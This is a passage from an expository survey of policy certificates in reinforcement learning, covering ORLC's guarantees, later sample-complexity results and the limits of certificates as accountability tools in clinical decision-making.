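None of this shows that the certificates are about the right size. If every certificate were ten times the true gap, the correlation would still be 1. If the certificates were calibrated, episodes with a certificate of 0.2 would have an average gap of about 0.2. But a valid certificate is never smaller than the gap, so the average could reach 0.2 only if every one of those gaps were 0.2.

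Certificates large enough to catch every bad case will also raise some false alarms. In the example with two treatments, the certificate for B was 0.46, although B's average was only 0.1 below A's. The data from 100 patients couldn't rule out a much larger gap, and a lower certificate would have been wrong in the cases where B really was that bad. Dividing all certificates by a constant would remove many false alarms, but it would also remove the guarantee, and choosing the constant requires the true gaps, which are known only in simulations. In the first version of the paper, Dann and colleagues warned that the certificates could greatly overestimate the gap, since they hadn't tuned the algorithms for practical performance.

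They also tested whether ORLC learns faster than UCBVI-BF and UBEV. To make the comparison fair, they adapted UBEV to dynamics that stay the same throughout an episode. On random problems with 20 states, four actions and episodes of ten steps, ORLC reached the best policy much sooner than both, and its advantage grew with 50 steps. UCBVI-BF's main regret term is optimal at both lengths, so the rates don't explain why it learned more slowly. The authors attribute the difference to ORLC's tighter margins. The graphs show only one run of each algorithm, so readers can't see how much the results vary, though the authors call these runs representative and report consistent results on other random problems.

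### Later theory

Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback Graphs*, extended IPOC bounds to learners that receive extra observations. A robot that moves up, for instance, may be able to tell from its sensors what the same move would have done in nearby positions. A feedback graph has an arrow from one state-action pair to another if trying the one also reveals an outcome of the other. For a version of EULER and ORLC that uses these observations, the authors proved a cumulative IPOC bound of order

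$$\sqrt{MH^2T} + M\hat{S}H^2$$

Here $M$ is the size of the largest set of state-action pairs whose arrows form no loop, and $\hat S$ is the largest number of states that can follow any one pair. $M$ equals $SA$ without extra observations and 1 if every pair reveals every other. For ORLC without a graph, the paper lists a $1/\varepsilon$ term of $SA\hat{S}H^2/\varepsilon$. In the example with 10 states, 40 actions and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, this term is at most 200,000 episodes instead of a million.

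*Policy certificates for accountable reinforcement learning* also introduces a new use for certificates. Suppose a robot has to learn several tasks in the same environment, and the rewards of all but one are known. Before each episode, it chooses to practice the task with the largest certificate. Once that certificate is below $\varepsilon$, so are all the others, and the robot has a good policy for every task. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of episodes this takes doesn't grow with the number of tasks.

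Researchers have since settled the basic rate for tabular problems. In work published in 2025, Zihan Zhang and three co-authors proved that $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best (recounted in Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*). The rate has $H^3$ where ORLC's has $H^2$ because it applies to time-dependent dynamics, where the learner has to estimate separate transition probabilities for each of the $H$ steps and can't pool the data. ORLC's main term also becomes $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ in that setting. The new rate is an advance because it has no additional $1/\varepsilon$ term, which makes it optimal for every $\varepsilon$ and not only for very small ones. With 10 states, 40 actions, five steps and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it comes to 200,000 episodes. The result concerns regret and the search for a good policy,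 and doesn't by itself settle whether valid certificates can shrink as fast.

Chen and Zhang (September 2026) study a similar question. The learner is given $m$ reward functions in advance, for example one for blood pressure and one for side effects, and must find a policy for each that is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. They prove that about $SAH^3\log m/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough. In each phase, the algorithm computes an optimistic and a conservative estimate of how well its current policies do on each reward. They call the difference a certificate gap, and the algorithm trains more on rewards with larger gaps in the next phase.

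These gaps are not certificates in the 2019 sense, because the conservative estimate may exceed the true value in any single phase. Keeping valid lower bounds narrow in every phase could take substantially more episodes than planned. Instead, the algorithm runs each executed policy eight more times and estimates the transitions from the new data alone. For an action with $n$ such trials, it multiplies the estimated future value by $n/(n+1)$. With high probability, the net overestimate for each reward, summed over all phases, is then at most $H\log(64m/\delta)$. The gaps are good enough for deciding what to practice, but a single gap can be too small or even negative, so a doctor couldn't rely on it for the next patient.

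Their experiments also show that a worst-case rate can be far from actual performance. On random problems with 10 states, five actions, six steps and 16 rewards, the algorithm's average error on the worst reward reached 0.1 after 2,048 episodes. The worst-case formula gives about 3 million episodes, even without constants and logarithms.

Most practical problems have too many states to count separately. One approach is to describe each state and action by $d$ known features and assume that rewards and transitions are linear in them. For such problems, Steier reports a rate of $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$, which doesn't depend on the number of states, and a later extension to Uniform-PAC bounds. Uniform-PAC bounds don't require the algorithm to output certificates. In October 2025 Steier listed as an open problem Uniform-PAC bounds for kernel methods and over-parameterized models under conditions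 that users can check from data. Existing results assume that the chosen class of value functions is closed under the backward calculation from one step to the previous one, which users can rarely verify.

Steier also warns against applying the linear bounds to features from an arbitrary deep network, because the linear assumption may be false and the resulting confidence misleading. ORLC-SI's certificates depend on a linear assumption too. If it fails, a certificate can be too small, and more data from the same patients won't necessarily correct it.

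## Does a certificate make a learning system accountable?

Dann and colleagues use the word "accountable" in a narrow sense. They call an algorithm accountable if it can quantify and reveal its performance while it learns, so that people can monitor it and intervene. They connect this to research on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. Most of that research, they write, concerned supervised learning, and little of it dealt with systems that make decisions in sequence.

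In law and government, accountability is usually a relationship in which one person has to explain and justify their conduct to another, who can question the explanation, pass judgment and impose consequences. Certificates help with part of this. A hospital that sees "return between 4.5 and 7, gap at most 3" before treating a patient has a warning, and it can set a threshold at which a doctor must review the case. If it stores the certificates, it also has a dated record of what the staff knew when they let a treatment go ahead. But certificates don't determine whether the doctor, the hospital or the developer has to answer for a bad result, to whom, or with what penalty.

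Outsiders could partly check such a record. Suppose the lower ends of the return certificates for 1,000 patients average 4.5 good visits. If the certificates are valid, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% chance that the patients' actual average is at least 4.1. An actual average of 3.8 would be strong evidence that something is wrong with the system. Outsiders could not check the optimality certificates this way, because nobody observes what the best policy would have achieved for these patients.

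### What an intervention does to learning

The paper's two examples of interventions affect the algorithm very differently. A company that cuts a customer's price when the certificate is too high still lets the algorithm run its policy. The algorithm collects the same data as before, so the theorems still apply, at least if the price doesn't affect the reward. (It might, if the reward is customer satisfaction.) False alarms would lead to unnecessary discounts, but they wouldn't slow the learning.

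A doctor who replaces the policy changes the data the algorithm learns from. In the first version of the paper, Dann and colleagues left it to future work to quantify how such interventions affect the speed of learning.

In the example with two treatments, ORLC proposes B because its success rate could be as high as 0.73. ORLC's formulas imply that it will keep proposing B if the clinician always gives A instead, though this is not a result from the paper. As the records on A grow, the upper end of A's range falls toward 0.6. B's margin depends only on B's own trials, which stay at 100, so the upper end of its range stays at 0.73. ORLC therefore proposes B for every later patient with the same certificate of 0.46. The certificates are still valid, but they have stopped shrinking, so the mistake IPOC bound no longer holds. The clinic can't become sure of A either, because the limit on A's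 gap falls from 0.205 toward 0.13 but never below it.

The clinician could instead allow every tenth proposal of B. If the averages stay at 0.6 and 0.5, ORLC first ranks A above B after about 1,400 patients, 140 of whom got B. Over this period, the quota spreads out the patients who get B but doesn't reduce their number. Without any intervention, ORLC would also have given B to about 140 of the 1,400, more than half of them one after another at the start.

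Another problem arises if the clinician overrules the system only for patients who look frail but whose records don't show it. B then goes to the sturdier patients, so its success rate looks better than it is. This breaks ORLC's assumption that a treatment has the same average result every time it is used in the same recorded state, so the certificates could be wrong. Steier discusses this problem, called confounding, for old clinical records, where a doctor's intuition may have both influenced the choice of treatment and reflected something about the patient's prospects. Overruling the system based on clinical judgment could bring the same bias into data that the system collects itself.

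Patients who differ from those ORLC-SI has seen could also have wide certificates for longer than others. If doctors take over whenever a certificate exceeds a threshold, and choose different treatments from those the system would have chosen, the system learns little about how its own proposals would have worked for these patients. Their certificates then stay wide, and the doctors keep taking over.

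The right intervention may depend on why the certificate is large. Dann and colleagues suggest comparing the certificate of the optimistic policy with that of the policy that looks best on the data so far. In the example, the certificates are 0.46 for B and 0.205 for A, so the system is running an experiment and a safer option is available. If each treatment had been tried only 20 times, with the same averages, ORLC would propose A with a certificate of 0.90. A also looks best on the data, and B's certificate would be nearly 1, so switching to B wouldn't help. The clinician would have to rely on knowledge from elsewhere.

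### What a valid certificate can miss

A return certificate limits the average outcome, not the outcome for any one patient. Even if the clinic knew that the average was exactly 6 good visits, and visits went well independently of each other, it would need a range of 3 to 9 to cover 95% of patients. The certificate also doesn't show whether a policy gives every patient six good visits or gives 60% of patients ten and the rest none. The final version of the paper lists risk-sensitive guarantees on the reward obtained in each episode as future work.

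The guarantee also depends on the model being right. Brunskill has described an example from education in which her group compared models of student learning with between 5 and 20 states. The more complicated models predicted held-out data better, but the 10-state model produced the best teaching policy. She attributes this to the models being misspecified. Planning assumed that the states captured everything about the past that mattered for the future, and they didn't. ORLC makes the same assumption when it works backwards through the visits. If the assumption is false, the certificates can be wrong too, even when the model fits held-out data well.

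Steier proposes a more specific test. The user fits a value function for each step on one part of the data, working back from the last step. On the other part, the user compares the fitted value of each action with the observed reward plus the fitted value of the next state. The model fails if the average squared difference exceeds $\varepsilon^2$ at any step. In this form, the test cannot distinguish model error from ordinary randomness. Suppose that 60% of final visits go well, whatever the patient's state, and the model correctly predicts 0.6. Each reward is 1 if the visit goes well and 0 otherwise, so the average squared difference is 0.24, and the model fails for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.49. The test also requires data from a random or otherwise diverse policy, which a clinic may be unable to collect safely.

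Certificates can also become wrong when the world changes. Suppose treatment A's success rate drops from 0.6 to 0.4 after 1,000 trials, perhaps because an infection has become resistant. After 100 more patients, A's average over all its trials is still 0.58, and ORLC's range for it is 0.51 to 0.65. The true rate is well below this range, which is slightly narrower than before. Steier recommends halting deployment if a certificate rises above the tolerance, since this can indicate a shift in the data or a degraded model. That works when unfamiliar kinds of patients arrive, as in the paper's simulation with ORLC-SI, but it wouldn't work here because the certificate doesn't rise.

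Certificates also don't cover anything the reward leaves out. In the blood pressure clinic, a policy that reaches the target range by overmedicating patients until some faint could have an excellent certificate. Brunskill has named complex objectives as one of her lab's main areas of work.

*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, *Science*, 2019), which Brunskill co-wrote, proposes a framework for designing algorithms that is meant to make it easier for the people who use them to specify safety and fairness constraints. The researchers call the resulting algorithms "Seldonian", after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. According to UMass Amherst, one application was predicting students' grades from entrance exam scores, with data from 43,303 students. A university could use such predictions to filter applicants, so it might want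 to rule out systematic errors against one group even if the predictions are accurate on average.

In the paper's experiments, the new algorithms avoided the dangerous behavior that standard ones produced. The researchers also developed an algorithm for treating diabetes, but they weren't ready to test it on real people, according to Stanford News (2019).

The two approaches could be combined. ORLC could, in principle, keep the policy the same and repeat its calculation with the number of fainting episodes in place of the reward. This would give a range for the expected number of fainting episodes under that policy, with slightly wider margins so that all the ranges hold at the same time. A doctor could then set a limit on each quantity. But this would only work for harms that someone has thought of and recorded.

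### Warning about exploration or preventing it

Policy certificates make exploration safer only if someone acts on them. Research on *safe exploration* tries to build the safety into the algorithm. The methods that Dann and colleagues discuss work in batches and guarantee that performance never gets worse from one policy to the next. Such a system treats a group of patients with one policy, computes a candidate from the results, and switches only if the candidate is, with high confidence, at least as good. Dann and colleagues call their own work "orthogonal" to this because it aims to show users how exploration affects performance and let them decide what to do, rather than to change how an algorithm explores.

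In the two-treatment example, a strict rule against getting worse would keep the clinic on A, because B is only guaranteed to work 27% of the time. The same problem arises with the clinician who always overrules ORLC. A certificate at least lets someone judge that learning about B is worth the risk, though the patient who bears the risk may not be the one who benefits. The paper doesn't discuss who should make that judgment, or whether the patient should see the certificate.

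A batch method needs *off-policy evaluation* to decide whether a candidate policy is good enough without trying it. This means estimating the return of a fixed policy from data collected under another one. A common technique, importance weighting, gives more weight to past patients whose treatment is more likely under the new policy than under the old one. If doctors chose between two drugs with equal probability at each of ten visits, only one patient in 1,024 would match a given new treatment plan at every visit, and that patient would get a weight of 1,024. The estimate is right on average but extremely noisy because it depends on so few patients.

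Importance weighting usually requires that the old policy chose its actions at random with known probabilities. ORLC and most other sample-efficient algorithms always pick the same action given the same data and state. Dann and colleagues considered treating all earlier episodes as if one random policy had produced them, but they point out that this introduces a bias that existing analyses don't account for. ORLC avoids the problem by keeping separate counts for each state and action, so it can combine records from patients who never received the same full sequence of treatments. This approach assumes that the states capture everything relevant.

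Off-policy evaluation can still be useful when there is too little data to find a good new policy. Steier notes that it only needs data on the situations the policy being evaluated would lead to, whereas optimization also needs data on the situations the best policy would reach.

### Certificates as a condition for deployment

Steier adds a test of whether the existing data cover the situations that the new policy would lead to. The user runs this test before applying the rule that the policy's certificate must be below a tolerance.

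The survey illustrates this with a 10-by-10 grid and 30-step episodes. A policy that moves at random supplies 5,000 episodes, but after reweighting they provide only as much information about the new policy as 74 of its own episodes. The required minimum is 200, so the new policy fails the first check. The user then collects 200 more episodes by running the new policy with some random moves added. The effective number of episodes rises to 312, and the new policy passes because its certificate is 0.12 of the maximum return, within the tolerance of 0.15.

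But the user got the extra data by running the policy that had just failed the check. This is harmless on a grid, but in a clinic each of those 200 episodes would be a patient's treatment. Any system that starts without data has the same problem. ORLC's first certificate for the blood pressure clinic is 10, so a clinic that required a certificate below 2 would never run the system unless it first lowered the certificates with data from the doctors' ordinary treatment decisions. Those data can't help with drugs that the doctors never use.

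The figure of 0.12 also seems optimistic, and Steier gives no calculation for it. With four moves per square, the 5,200 episodes contain about 390 observations of each move in each square if they are spread evenly. ORLC's margins would still be so wide that its certificate would be at the maximum, 1. A narrower certificate would need a different method or stronger assumptions about the grid.

A clinic may also care less about how far a policy is from the best possible one than about whether it beats current practice. An optimality certificate doesn't answer this. A return certificate might, if its lower end is above the return of current practice, but ORLC's lower ends are often far too low. Wang (2026), in *The Certification Exponent*, asks how many logged episodes are needed to certify that a new policy is better than the old one. The method must be *sound*, which means that if the new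 policy isn't better, the chance of ever certifying it is at most $\delta$. For a new policy that really is better, the expected number of episodes $\tau$ before any sound method certifies it satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{K^\star}, \qquad K^\star = \inf_{q}\ \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, q)$$

$P$ is the true probability distribution of the logged episodes. Each alternative $q$ is the distribution that the old policy would produce in a world where the new policy is no better. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}$ measures how much evidence an episode provides on average against such a world, and $K^\star$ is the divergence for the world that is hardest to rule out.

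For example, suppose a clinic has been choosing between treatments A and B by coin flip. A works for 60% of patients and B for 50%, and the clinic wants to certify that giving everyone A would be better. The hardest alternative to rule out is that both work 55% of the time. This gives $K^\star \approx 0.0051$, so with $\delta = 0.05$, any sound method needs at least about 590 patients on average. If the clinic has been giving B to only one patient in ten, the number rises to about 1,630.

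Wang also constructs a method that comes close to this limit. It works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on each logged episode. On average, the bets make money if the new policy is better and don't if it isn't. The method certifies the policy when the money reaches $1/\delta$, which is 1,000 units for $\delta = 0.001$. If the new policy is no better, the probability of reaching that amount is at most $\delta$, however long the betting goes on. The gambler can also place fair bets on which actions the old policy will choose. These make no money on average, but they offset some of the losses from bad luck and so allow larger bets on whether the new policy is better.

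In seven simulated tests with $\delta = 0.001$, the theoretical minimum ranged from 25 to 2,349 episodes, and the method's median ranged from 31 to 3,647. In the hardest test, an off-policy method from 2015 needed 65,536 episodes. In some tests, the new policy had to remember a cue, while the old policy chose at random between two actions at each step. Each extra step multiplied the minimum by 2.1 to 2.5, mainly because about half of the remaining episodes no longer matched what the new policy would have done.

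These certificates apply to a single decision to replace a fixed policy, not to a system that changes its policy after every patient. Wang also assumes that the old policy's action probabilities are known. A company can record them for a dialogue system, but doctors don't usually choose treatments with known probabilities.

If the new policy takes actions that the old one never took, even an unlimited log may not be enough to certify that the new policy is better. The log doesn't rule out the worst possible reward for those actions, so a sound method can certify the new policy only if it would be better even in that case. Suppose a clinic gives everyone drug A, which works 60% of the time, and the new policy would give a tenth of patients a new drug, C. If C always worked, the success rate would rise to 64%. But the records don't rule out that C never works, which would lower the rate to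 54%. Wang found that certification was impossible in 26 of 40 random problems with actions missing from the log, although the new policy was better in 18 of those 26.
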